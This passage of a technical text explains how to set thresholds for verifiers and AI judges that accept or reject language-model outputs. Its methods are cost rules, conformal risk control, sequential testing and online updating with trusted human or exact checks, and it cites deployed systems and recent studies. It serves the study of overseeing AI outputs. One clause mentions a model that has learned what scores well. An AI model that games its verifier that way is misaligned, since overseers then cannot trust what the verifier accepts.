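The actual cost uses the threshold the system applies, while the minimum cost uses the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the same data. The verifier ranks the outputs the same way in both, so the difference between them is the loss from placing the threshold badly. The developer can set π to the base rate expected in deployment, even if the test data have a different one.

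The table applies this to the normal distributions above, with costs of 9 and 1. The last column gives the cost of rejecting everything, which in both cases is lower than the cost of accepting everything.

| Correct outputs | Threshold (log-likelihood-ratio) | Actual cost per 100 outputs | Minimum cost | Loss from the threshold | Cost of rejecting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.81 | 36 | 36 | 0 | 80 |
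| 80% | 3.58 | 63 | 36 | 27 | 80 |
| 20% | 0.81 | 63 | 18 | 45 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.58 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 20 |

The AUC is 0.92 in every row, so it doesn't reveal the problems in the second and third rows. In the third row, the developer kept a threshold that was right for a base rate of 80% after the rate had fallen to 20%. The resulting cost is 63 points, more than three times the cost of rejecting everything. Moving the threshold to 3.58 lowers the cost to 18 points, and only a better verifier could lower it further. This is just 2 points less than the cost of rejecting everything, a saving that may not cover the cost of running the verifier.

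Ferrer recommends dividing the actual cost by the cost of the best decision that ignores the verifier. A ratio above 1 means that the developer would do better without the verifier. In the third row, the ratio is about 3.2.

Brümmer and colleagues tested a standard speaker verifier on some very clean recordings, where it separated speakers almost perfectly. At the threshold that makes the two error rates equal, each would have been about 0.1%. But the recordings differed from those used for calibration, and at some base rates the calibrated threshold led to many more errors than always giving the more common answer. A developer who saw only the 0.1% figure would have expected the verifier to work very well.

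The minimum cost can be too optimistic on a small test set, because the search for the best threshold also fits chance features of that set. In the ten-output example, the minimum cost is 3 and the Platt threshold of 3.30 gives a cost of 4, but nobody could have known beforehand that a threshold just above 2.2 would do better. Ferrer and colleagues found that two ways of estimating a similar minimum differed by up to 20% on test sets with a few hundred genuine pairs of recordings. A small gap between the actual and minimum costs is therefore not a reason to move the threshold.

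### Thresholds in deployed systems

OpenAI's automated code reviewer comes close to the cost rule. It reads a proposed change to a program and comments on possible bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want it to raise findings with a high value of

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Here C_saved is the cost that a correct finding avoids. The programmer pays the verification cost whether or not the finding is correct. A comment is worth making when this value is positive, which happens when

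P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. The threshold is 0.12 for a bug that would waste two hours later and 0.83 for one that would waste 8 minutes. For a typo that would waste 2 minutes, the threshold is above 1, so the reviewer should not comment even if it is certain. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about typos in a personal research notebook.

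With these costs, the reviewer should report many doubtful findings about serious bugs, but OpenAI chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people stop using a noisy tool, so a false alarm does much more harm than the minutes it wastes. If that harm is equivalent to losing 100 minutes, the threshold for the two-hour bug rises from 0.12 to 0.48. They call their balance between missed bugs and false alarms "an opinionated guess", so it didn't come from measured costs. Users can change the balance with written instructions to report anything from only the most critical and certain problems to as many findings as possible. A new model may strike a different balance in response to the same instruction.

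The verifiers that OpenAI uses to train its coding models have the opposite priority. Their false alarms don't waste a programmer's time, so they can be over-sensitive to catch more errors. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one verifier for both training and code review risks failure in both. In deployment, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure suggests that many comments were useful, but it doesn't measure precision, because a programmer may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. It also doesn't count the bugs the reviewer missed.

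Wikimedia set its thresholds by error rates instead of costs. A score of 0.955 from ORES did not mean a 95.5% chance that an edit was damaging, so Wikimedia let developers look up the threshold that would achieve a chosen result on test data. In Wikimedia's filter definitions for Finnish Wikipedia, the filter for edits that may be bad had to catch at least 90% of bad edits while flagging as few edits as possible. The filter for edits that were very likely bad had to catch as many bad edits as possible while ensuring that at least 90% of the edits it flagged were bad. Users could then choose between broad coverage and accuracy.

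A precision target of 90% is looser than a probability threshold of 0.9, because precision is an average over everything above the threshold. If half of the accepted outputs have a 98% chance of being good and the other half have an 82% chance, the precision is 90%. But if accepting a bad output costs 9 and rejecting a good one costs 1, accepting an output from the second half costs 1.62 on average, while rejecting it costs 0.82.

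The lookup was also meant to save people from updating their tools by hand for each new model. The threshold for catching 90% of damaging edits on English Wikipedia was 0.173 in Halfak (2017), *New models coming to ORES*, and 0.093 in the figures Wikimedia published that August. Halfak explained that tools could read the current value automatically.

Automatically looking up the threshold for a target didn't always work. In November 2017, after Wikimedia changed the thresholds for its database Wikidata, a user complained that half of their watchlist was marked "very likely damaging", although the edits came from trusted users. In September 2018, Catrope reported in *Updated ORES models can no longer satisfy configured threshold requirements* that new models for the Finnish, Hebrew, Persian and Russian Wikipedias could no longer meet their targets. For one Finnish model, no available threshold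 reached even 15% precision. Some filters disappeared and others became useless, and the team noticed only because another page produced error notices. Catrope added that nobody had re-evaluated the thresholds since first setting them. Someone still has to check whether the target is achievable and whether the resulting threshold is useful.

When Wikimedia prepared to use newer models in 2023, it planned to count how many edits each candidate *Revert Risk* threshold would flag and compare the result with the old labels. That comparison would reveal a sudden jump like the one on Wikidata before users saw it. Wikimedia also preferred to use one threshold for all wikis. If vandalism is more common on some wikis than on others, a single threshold will have a different precision on each.

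OpenAI's moderation service checks text and images for harmful content. For each category, such as harassment or violence, it returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag. OpenAI recommends starting with the overall flag and using the scores for tasks such as routing cases to human reviewers. It describes the scores as signals for a developer's own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. For example, a refusal that discusses harmful content can trigger a flag even though it is safe.

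OpenAI also warns that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration. If a developer blocks everything that scores above 0.8, an upgrade could change the error rates even though the threshold stays the same. To detect this, the developer needs to rescore a fixed set of labelled examples after each upgrade. Choosing a new threshold also requires a record of the costs or error rates used to set the old one.

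Sometimes a verifier is discontinued. Perspective API, which publishers and platforms use to score comments, will close on December 31, 2026, without direct migration support, according to its shutdown notice. A site that hides comments above a certain Perspective score can't use the same threshold with another service. If it has kept labelled comments and knows the costs of its errors, it can score those comments with the new service and calculate a new threshold.

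## Choosing the threshold from a limit on errors

A developer who can't quantify how bad errors are may still be able to set a limit on them, such as "at most 5% of users may receive a wrong answer". Wikimedia set limits like this and looked up each threshold on test data, but a threshold that just meets a limit on one sample will often exceed it on the next. Conformal risk control adds a small margin to the count of errors, which guarantees that the limit holds on average for new outputs like the labelled ones. It requires trusted labels, but doesn't require base rates, calibrated probabilities or a measure of how bad each error is.

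### Counting accepted errors

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give every labelled case a loss that can never rise as the threshold gets stricter. Here the loss is 1 if the system accepts a wrong output and 0 otherwise, so a rejected output always has a loss of 0. Suppose a developer has n labelled outputs and some threshold accepts k wrong ones. The rule allows that threshold if

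(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. The developer uses the most lenient threshold that the rule allows.

With 200 labelled outputs and a limit of 5%, k + 1 can be at most 10.05, so the threshold may let through at most 9 wrong outputs. The developer sorts the wrong outputs by score, highest first, sets the threshold at the tenth score, and accepts only outputs that score above it. If the 200 contain fewer than ten wrong outputs, the system can accept everything. With fewer than 19 labelled outputs, the system has to reject everything, because even k = 0 gives more than 5%. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 labelled outputs.

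The added 1 allows for the new output, which might be wrong and still pass. If it is wrong, it and the 200 make 201 wrong outputs. Let t be the most lenient threshold that accepts at most 10 of them. The developer's threshold is at least as strict as t, because it accepts at most 9 of the 200 and at most one more. Under exchangeability, the new output is equally likely to be any of the 201, so the chance that either threshold accepts it is at most 10/201, just under 5%.

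Each labelled output should come from a different prompt. Ten answers to one prompt share the same offset and often the same errors, so they provide less information than ten answers to ten prompts. If labelled outputs share prompts, the argument above also no longer applies to an answer to a new prompt.

### Order across prompts decides how much the system accepts

The rule uses the scores only for sorting. If the developer doubles every score and adds 7, or replaces each score s with e^s, the tenth-highest wrong output stays the same, and the system accepts the same answers. An ordinal score is therefore enough to meet the limit.

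The guarantee holds for any verifier, even one that gives random scores. If 40% of outputs are wrong and the scores are random, the rule accepts about 12.5% of outputs, because 40% of 12.5% is 5%. A better verifier lets the system accept more correct outputs under the same limit.

Prompt offsets reduce this benefit because they change how answers to different prompts rank against each other. Suppose that 100 of the 200 labelled outputs answer prompts like A from the running example. Of these, 80 are correct and score 1.2, and 20 are wrong and score −0.8. The other 100 answer prompts like B, and all of them are wrong, with different scores between 3.1 and 4.0. The tenth-highest wrong score is above 3.1, so the threshold accepts nine wrong answers and none of the 80 correct ones. If the reward model had scored every answer to the B-like prompts five points lower, the tenth-highest wrong score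 would be −0.8. That threshold would also meet the 5% limit, but it would accept all 80 correct answers and no wrong ones.

A developer can first improve how the score orders the cases, for example by combining it with information about the prompt, and then apply the rule to the combined score. The developer must fit the combination on cases other than the 200 used to set the threshold.

### What the limit guarantees

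*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the expected loss in the guarantee is an average over the calibration data and the new output. A developer has only one calibration set, so the threshold it produces may have a true error rate above the limit. With 200 cases, a 5% limit and no tied scores, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points around its average and exceeds 5% about 45% of the time. A developer who wants to be 95% sure of staying below 5% can allow only 4 wrong outputs instead of 9.

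Angelopoulos and colleagues measured this variation on medical images. They set a 10% limit on the average share of a polyp that a model failed to mark, and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across splits.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, applied the rule to a language model that had to solve mathematics problems within about 4,000 tokens. Their score needs no separate verifier. It takes the tenth of the answer's tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities and averages their surprise, which is higher for less probable tokens. The system submits an answer if this score is low enough. With 300 labelled problems and a limit of 6.5%, the threshold could let through up to 18 wrong answers on those problems. On 300 other problems from the Omni-MATH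 collection, wrong submissions fell from 30.3% to 5.8% of all problems, and correct ones fell from 29.3% to 16.7%. Across 36 combinations of model, token budget and limit, the rate of wrong submissions on the test problems was within the limit in 28. Some misses are expected because the guarantee holds only on average.

The system answered only 22.5% of the Omni-MATH problems (16.7% correctly and 5.8% incorrectly), so about a quarter of its answers were wrong. It still met the 6.5% limit because the limit applies to errors as a share of all problems, including those it left unanswered.

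### Errors among accepted outputs

Suppose a system handles 1,000 outputs, 300 of which are wrong, and accepts 400, 50 of which are wrong. Its error rate can mean three things.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted, as a share of all outputs | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, as a share of accepted outputs | 50 of 400 | 12.5% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, as a share of wrong outputs (false accept rate) | 50 of 300 | 16.7% |

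Conformal risk control limits the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted. It can also limit the share of wrong outputs that are accepted, if the developer applies the rule to wrong outputs only. People who read the accepted answers usually care about the share of those answers that are wrong. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a hospital whose contract for a clinical assistant caps faulty answers at 5% of all answers released.

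The rule doesn't work for this second rate, because a stricter threshold can raise it. In the running example, raising the threshold from −1 to 2 increases the rate from 75% to 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a loss can rise in this way, conformal risk control can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, use a statistical test instead. Suppose a threshold accepts m labelled outputs, of which k are wrong. If the true error rate among accepted outputs were exactly α, the probability of seeing k or fewer errors would be

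p = P(Binomial(m, α) ≤ k)

A small p means the true rate is probably below α. With no errors, p is (1 − α)^m. For 300 accepted outputs and a limit of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so 300 accepted outputs without an error support an upper bound of about 1% at 95% confidence. With one error in 300, the bound rises to 1.6%, and with three errors, to 2.6%. Only accepted outputs count, so a system that accepts a quarter of its outputs has to produce about 1,200 to get 300. If the developer has already fixed the threshold, the rejected outputs don't need labels.

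Testing many thresholds and keeping any that passes would break the guarantee, because each test has a chance of passing a bad threshold. *Learn then Test* therefore orders the thresholds before looking at the labels, usually from strictest to most lenient. The developer tests them in turn, stops at the first failure and uses the last one that passed. This procedure can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test. At 95% confidence, the chance of that is at most 5%, however many thresholds are in the sequence.

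The alternative is to divide the permitted chance of a mistake among all the thresholds, which takes more data. For ten thresholds, a 10% limit and 90% confidence, Chen and Li calculate that a threshold needs at least 44 accepted cases without an error. With sequential testing, 22 are enough. But sequential testing starts with the strictest threshold, which must therefore accept at least 22 cases, and it stops immediately if the highest-scoring outputs include too many errors. The developer can start at several points in the list, but the test at each one is then stricter.

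Chen and Li also looked for thresholds that would limit errors among submitted answers. Using their main score, they found such a threshold in 49 of 72 attempts on the problem collection they had used for training, but in only 3 of 72 on Omni-MATH, all three for a limit of 30%.

The same kind of limit can apply to a judge's comparisons. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) accepts a cheap judge's verdict when the judge's confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the pair of responses to a stronger judge. On a subset of Chatbot Arena where GPT-4's agreement with people almost never reached 80%, this method guaranteed more than 80% agreement and gave a verdict on almost 80% of the pairs. The guarantee covers only agreement about which response people prefer.

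### When no useful threshold exists

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, searched for thresholds that limit errors among the answers a system gives out. Although the title refers to conformal risk control, this is the second rate in the table, and the guarantee holds with 90% confidence. The study covered six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and eight data sets, for tasks such as finding names in a text, answering factual questions and extracting structured records. Using up to six confidence scores per model and limits from 5% to 20% gave 716 combinations.

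Some of these tasks give partial credit, so the binomial test doesn't apply directly. Kotte compared three other ways to bound the error rate. The Hoeffding bound uses only the number of accepted cases and their average error, while the empirical Bernstein bound also uses how much the errors vary. After 300 accepted outputs with no error, the upper bound on the true rate is 7.1% with Hoeffding and 2.3% with empirical Bernstein, compared with 0.8% for the binomial test at 90% confidence. The third method simulates a gambler who bets that the error rate is below the limit, gaining a little on each good output and losing more on each bad one. If the true rate is at or above the limit, the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by ten, so a gain that large is evidence that the true rate is below the limit.

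The Hoeffding bound found a threshold for 51 of the 716 combinations, the Bernstein bound for 72 and the betting method for 80, so even the betting method found none for almost nine in ten combinations. No threshold exceeded its error limit on the test data. Over five random splits, each method had one violation among several hundred thresholds, so the guarantees were reliable.

Better statistics can help only so much, because the system may simply produce too many wrong answers. Suppose 240 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the limit among accepted answers is 10%. Even a perfect verifier, which accepts all 760 correct answers first, can add only 84 wrong ones before the share of errors reaches 10%. The system must therefore reject at least 156 answers. If μ is the share of all answers that are wrong, the minimum share to reject is

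(μ − α) / (1 − α)

This gives 15.6% for the example, which matches the largest model's error rate on one of the name-finding tasks. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions, the models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so a 10% limit would require rejecting at least 78% of answers. No method found a threshold there, even for a limit of 20%. The models' error rate on extracting records was only 3%, so the system could accept everything.

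Real verifiers have to reject more than this minimum because they don't rank perfectly. The best single score on each data set had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.82, and combining several scores never produced a threshold where single scores had failed to. Loosening the limit to 40% helped more. The best bound then gave a threshold for 28% of the name-finding combinations and 13% of the question-answering ones, although up to four in ten accepted answers could be wrong. Measuring the overall error rate on a small labelled sample is therefore a useful first step, since it can rule out a limit before the developer collects enough labels to set a threshold.

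Kotte also chose thresholds on one data set and used them on another, with a limit of 10%. In 14 of 16 such runs, the error rate among emitted answers broke the limit. The models were wrong on 40 to 84% of the new questions, so even a perfect verifier would have had to reject at least a third of the answers. A method that adjusts the threshold after each answer also failed in 14 of 16 runs at every speed of adjustment, and the runs that complied rejected nearly everything. (The adjustment rule printed in the paper lowers the threshold after errors, which would let more answers through. If the experiments used it in that form, they are weak evidence about adaptive thresholds in general.)

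A monitor that released answers only while the accumulated evidence supported the limit never violated it in the same 16 runs. On easier data it released 65 to 97% of answers. But it needs a trusted label for every output, including those it withholds. Kotte proves that if the data can change arbitrarily, no method that learns only from released answers can give the same guarantee and still release anything.

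Khosravi and Huo offer a related method for a model that its owner keeps retraining. The method runs a separate bet for each candidate threshold and uses the most lenient threshold whose bet has succeeded. The limit on errors among released answers then holds at all times simultaneously, up to a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. The method also needs a check on every output and assumes that less confident outputs are never more reliable than more confident ones.

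### Replacing a judge's fixed threshold

*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed and controlled thresholds on the scores of an AI judge, which rated answers to factual questions from 0 to 100. The fixed thresholds accepted answers rated at least 80, 85, 90, 95 or 99. For the controlled version, the researchers scored the severity of each answer's error from 0 to 1, based on how far its meaning was from the closest reference answer. They then used a variant of conformal risk control to limit the average severity over all answers, counting rejected answers as 0.

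The table shows how much lower the average severity was among accepted answers than among rejected ones.

| Limit on average severity | Matching fixed threshold | Reduction with fixed threshold | Reduction with controlled threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80 | 9.0% | 46.5% |
| 0.10 | 90 | 8.9% | 65.3% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 12.8% | 98.9% |

With the fixed thresholds, accepted answers were only slightly more accurate than rejected ones, even when acceptance required a rating of 99 out of 100. A developer who requires a rating of 80 in the hope of keeping errors to 20% is treating the judge's rating as an absolute probability that the answer is correct.

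Both versions used the same judge's ratings, so the improvement came from using labels to place the threshold. A simple search on the same labelled answers might have found a similar threshold, but without the guarantee. The percentages don't show how many good answers the stricter thresholds rejected. When Pang and colleagues replaced the judge's rating with a measure of how closely an answer agreed with other answers to the same question, the reduction at the 0.20 limit rose from 46.5% to 86.0%.

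### Updating thresholds from trusted checks

A system can also keep adjusting its thresholds while it runs. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called Selective Strong Verification. A weaker verifier scores each output between 0 and 1, and the system defers to a trusted check, such as a person or an exact test, when the score lies between a lower and an upper threshold. The developer sets separate limits on the false accept and false reject rates. How often the system defers depends on these limits and the verifier, not on the resources the trusted check needs.

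The upper threshold moves only when a trusted check finds that an output is wrong. Let α be the limit on the false accept rate, η a step size and q the probability that the system checks an output with that score. The update is then

- up by η(1 − α)/q if the wrong output scored above the upper threshold
- down by ηα/q otherwise

Suppose α is 10%, η is 0.01, and the system checks every output between the thresholds and a random 10% of those above the upper one. Each wrong output it finds above the upper threshold raises that threshold by 0.09, and each one it finds between the two lowers it by 0.001. If 10 of 100 wrong outputs are above the upper threshold and 90 are between the two, the system checks on average one of the 10 and all of the 90. The one raises the threshold by 0.09 and the 90 together lower it by 0.09, so the changes cancel, because the false accept rate is exactly 10%. If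 20 of the 100 were above the upper threshold, it would on average rise by 0.18 and fall by 0.08, a net increase of 0.10.

The lower threshold works the same way in reverse. It moves only when a check finds that an output is correct, and it falls when the system would have rejected too many correct outputs.

The system needs random checks above the upper threshold because it otherwise gets no feedback on whether the outputs it accepts there are correct. If the verifier began to score almost everything above the threshold, the system would accept almost every wrong output and have no signal to become stricter. It needs random checks below the lower threshold for the same reason. Dividing by q makes up for the outputs it doesn't check. If it checks one output in ten, for example, each checked output counts as ten.

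The guarantee makes no assumptions about the prompts, the language model or the verifier. With probability 1 − δ, the false accept rate after N wrong outputs is at most α plus

(1 + 2η/q) / (ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ) / (Nq)) + ln(4/δ) / (3Nq)

Here q is the lowest probability of a check. With the settings above and 95% confidence, this margin is 43 percentage points after 1,000 wrong outputs and 3 points after 100,000. The theorem therefore guarantees little until the system has produced many thousands of wrong outputs. More frequent random checks reduce the margin but use more resources.

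The steps are in units of the score, so the method isn't purely ordinal. If nearly all of a judge's scores fall between 0.97 and 1, a step of 0.09 is wider than that whole range. Rescaling the scores or choosing a smaller step would help, but a smaller step also makes the first part of the margin larger.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on competition mathematics and small Sudoku puzzles. With both limits set at 15%, the measured error rates settled near 15% on both tasks. In the Sudoku test, the system checked each digit a language model proposed, and one wrong digit could ruin the puzzle.

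| Method | Puzzles solved | Trusted checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both limits at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both limits at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both limits at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Both limits at 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Cheap verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |

Error limits of 1% cut the number of trusted checks by 46% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The reduction in checks was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the less trusted verifier's scores were less decisive. On those problems, the system solved 60% using 2 trusted checks per problem, compared with 63.5% using 2.8 when it sent everything to the trusted check.

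As with calibration error, the error limits apply to an average over everything the system handles, so the error rate on one kind of prompt can be far above the limit.

### Several verifiers with separate thresholds

In October 2026, Hajihashemi and Shen's *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* extended the method to a pool of cheap verifiers. Each verifier has its own pair of thresholds, because outputs scored 0.8 by one verifier may be correct more often than outputs scored 0.8 by another. For each output, the system picks one verifier at random and updates only that verifier's thresholds. Over time, it becomes more likely to pick verifiers that are cheap and whose scores agree with the trusted checks.

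The extension also changes the score by using a logistic regression for each verifier, which combines the verifier's rating of an answer with the share of the language model's other answers to the same question that agree with that answer. The system refits each regression as trusted checks accumulate.

In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each question, and two small Qwen models acted as the cheap verifiers. Both error limits were 20%. The table compares the false accept rates with those of Selective Strong Verification using either verifier alone.

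| Data set | Smaller verifier alone | Larger verifier alone | Both, with extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77% | 58% | 16% |
| Zebra Logic | 56% | 84% | 18% |
| TriviaQA | 40% | 33% | 20% |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 48% | 26% | 14% |

With one verifier, errors exceeded the limit on every data set. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows a margin that can be very large for runs as short as the MATH run, with its 400 problems and at most 2,000 answers. The extension has a similar guarantee for the pool as a whole, with a margin that depends on how many outputs each verifier has handled, so its success here also goes beyond what the theorem guarantees.

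The extension also solved more problems at a lower total cost on all four data sets. On MATH, it solved 73% of problems, compared with 68% and 70% for the single verifiers. Without any information about difficulty, it chose the smaller verifier 55% of the time on easy problems and 19% on hard ones.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from having two verifiers. On MATH, the verifiers rated even wrong answers 0.83 to 0.84 on average, so the ratings alone hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, and agreement among the answers may have provided much of the missing information. Testing one verifier with the agreement measure would separate the two effects. For MATH and TriviaQA, the trusted check was an AI judge, GPT-4o, so the error rates on those data sets measure disagreement with GPT-4o and don't account for any mistakes it made.

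## When a threshold stops holding

A correctly fitted threshold works for outputs like the labelled ones used to fit it. It can stop working, even if neither it nor the verifier changes, when the system writes more drafts per prompt, users bring different tasks, or the language model has learned what scores well.

### More drafts for each prompt

Suppose a verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers, and a language model can only produce wrong answers to a certain prompt. If the model writes 32 independent drafts, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98^32, or 48%.

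In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) replayed stored answers to mathematics problems with simulated verifiers. Problems received attempts in rotation, each until the verifier accepted one of its answers, with a budget averaging 16 attempts per problem. The table shows the results for Pythia-1.4B, a small language model that fails most of these problems.

| False accept rate per attempt | Problems with a correct accepted answer | Problems with a wrong accepted answer |
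|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.6% | 0% |
| 1% | 13.6% | 15.4% |
| 2% | 14.2% | 30.3% |
| 5% | 12.7% | 79.4% |
| 10% | 8.4% | 91.6% |

If every problem got exactly 16 attempts, a false accept rate of 5% would lead to an accepted wrong answer on at most 56% of problems. The measured figure is higher because a problem leaves the queue once it has an accepted answer, and its unused attempts go to the remaining problems. At a false accept rate of 10%, every problem ended with an accepted answer, and more than nine in ten of these answers were wrong.

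Bae also set thresholds on real reward models and tested them on problems that Llama 3.1 8B rarely solves. With one general reward model and a threshold meant to accept 1% of wrong answers, the accepted answer was correct on 3.7% of the problems and wrong on 16.2%. A perfect verifier would have found a correct answer to 97.7% of the problems within the same budget.

Even an unlimited number of drafts can't make up for false accepts. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, consider a verifier that only says yes or no. Let p be the share of drafts that are correct and α the false accept rate, and suppose the verifier never rejects a correct draft. As the number of drafts grows, the chance that best-of-N returns a correct one approaches

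p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

With α at 2%, this ceiling is 98% for a prompt where half of the drafts are correct, but only 34% where one in a hundred is. A verifier with false rejects and no false accepts has no such ceiling. If it rejects half of the correct drafts and one draft in a hundred is correct, the system needs about 460 drafts instead of 230 for a 90% chance of success, but the developer can bring that chance as close to 100% as they want by generating more drafts.

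Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false accepts cap performance while false rejects only slow it. That is true when a verifier makes one kind of error, but most make both. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula that covers both. Let β be the false reject rate. A draft is correct and accepted with probability a = (1 − β)p, and the verifier accepts it, right or wrong, with probability s = a + α(1 − p). If the system picks at random among the accepted drafts, it returns a correct answer with probability

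(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the ceiling, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one draft. If there are any false accepts, false rejects lower the ceiling too. For p = 20% and α = 10%, the ceiling falls from 71% with no false rejects to 56% when the verifier rejects half of the correct drafts.

In this formula, the precision for any one prompt is a / s, whatever the number of drafts. Precision over all prompts still falls as N grows. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with 90% of drafts correct, and the other half are impossible. Suppose also that the verifier accepts every correct draft and 2% of wrong ones. With one draft per prompt, 98% of accepted answers are correct. With 32, the easy prompts produce only slightly more accepted answers, but nearly half of the impossible ones now produce an accepted wrong answer, and precision drops to 68%.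 Real prompts can differ almost this much. Llama 3 8B solves problems from one mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average, but it almost never solves 44 of 128 problems, by Iyengar's count.

Both results assume that drafts for the same prompt are independent, but drafts from one language model often repeat the same mistakes, and the verifier misses the same mistakes each time. Suppose the 2% average comes from a tenth of the impossible prompts, where the verifier accepts 20% of wrong drafts, and it accepts none on the rest. With 32 drafts per prompt, the verifier then accepts at least one wrong draft almost every time on that tenth, which is about 10% of the impossible prompts instead of the 48% expected if drafts were independent.

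Additional judges also help less when they make the same mistakes. Iyengar tested eight AI judges on answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same change cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised it for correct ones by 7%. More votes raise the ceiling only if they reduce the ratio of wrong to correct acceptances, which a developer can check on labelled answers.

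One remedy, proposed by Rho and Lee, is to raise the threshold as N, the number of drafts, increases. A more general remedy is to calibrate the whole procedure. For each labelled prompt, the developer generates as many drafts as the deployed system will, selects one in the same way, and gets a trusted label for it. The resulting data reflect any dependence between the drafts, but the calibration is valid only for that N.

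The best threshold can change a lot between small values of N, the number of attempts. In Iyengar's analysis of a coding agent, a threshold of 0.5 on an AI judge's score lowered the share of software issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1% when there was one attempt per issue, because the judge rejected correct patches and no other attempt could replace them. A planning method that used labelled trial runs selected no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. The analysis counts a missing patch as no better than a wrong one, so a developer who considers wrong patches worse might keep the threshold even for a single attempt.

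### New tasks and new mixes of tasks

A limit on the error rate over all prompts can allow a much higher error rate on a rare kind of prompt. Suppose accepted errors may make up at most 2% of a system's outputs, and legal questions make up 5% of its traffic. If all the accepted errors are on legal questions, the system can get 40% of those questions wrong and still meet the limit. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) states that, in general, if the overall limit is α and a group's share of the cases is w, the error rate within the group can be as high as α / w. The paper derives this bound for the separate fields of an AI agent's actions, but it holds for any division into groups.

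The same arithmetic shows how a threshold can fail when only the mix changes. If legal questions grow from 5% to 20% of traffic and 40% of them still get a wrong accepted answer, the overall error rate rises from 2% to 8%, although the system does no worse on any task. A new mix usually changes the base rate too, which changes the best threshold for a given trade-off between wrong accepts and wrong rejects. If the limit applies to errors among accepted answers, w is the task's share of accepted answers, so a task whose answers the system seldom accepts has even less protection.

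Fitting a separate threshold to each task removes this problem, because each task then has its own limit, but it takes more labels. Conformal risk control needs at least 49 labelled outputs for a limit of 2%, so twenty tasks need at least 980. With only 49 labels for a task, the threshold must let through none of that task's labelled errors. Being 95% confident of a 1% limit takes about 300 labels for each task.

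A developer could instead keep one threshold and tighten the overall limit. Guaranteeing a 2% limit on a task with a 5% share would require an overall limit of 0.1%, which takes at least 999 labels and makes the system reject more answers on every other task. Rahman and colleagues pool the rarest groups and fit one threshold to the pool. This is practical, but the guarantee then covers only the pool as a whole, so one group inside it can still exceed the limit.

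Rahman and colleagues give a standard bound on a threshold's error rate when new outputs differ from the labelled ones. If a fixed threshold meets a limit α on the labelled outputs, its error rate on the new outputs is at most α plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Suppose the limit is 5% and a tenth of the outputs now come from a new kind of prompt, while the rest are as before. The distance is at most 10 percentage points, so the error rate is at most 15%.

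That figure is a share of all outputs. If the system accepts only a quarter of them, the same shift could in the worst case raise the share of accepted outputs that are wrong from 5% to 45%. A developer also can't estimate the distance from unlabelled text, because it depends on which outputs are wrong as well as on what they look like.

Thresholds often don't carry over to new data, as tests by Kotte and by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski showed. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to guard against this. They had two language models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, choose among fixed options, such as the topic of a news story. A model answered only if a score for the risk of error was low enough. They set the threshold with *Learn then Test* so that, with 90% confidence, at most 10% of the answers given should be wrong. The labels came from the original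 tasks and from two extra tasks that stood in for unfamiliar ones.

They then changed the conditions in nine ways, including new subjects, different proportions of topics, and reworded options. With three training runs per model, this gave 27 tests. The table shows how many exceeded the 10% limit and what share of inputs the model answered.

| Method | Smaller model: over the limit | Smaller model: answered | Larger model: over the limit | Larger model: answered |
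|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | 15 | 43% | 5 | 56% |
| Learned risk score | 5 | 38% | 3 | 56% |
| Full system, with a stricter threshold for unfamiliar inputs | 4 | 33% | 6 | 60% |
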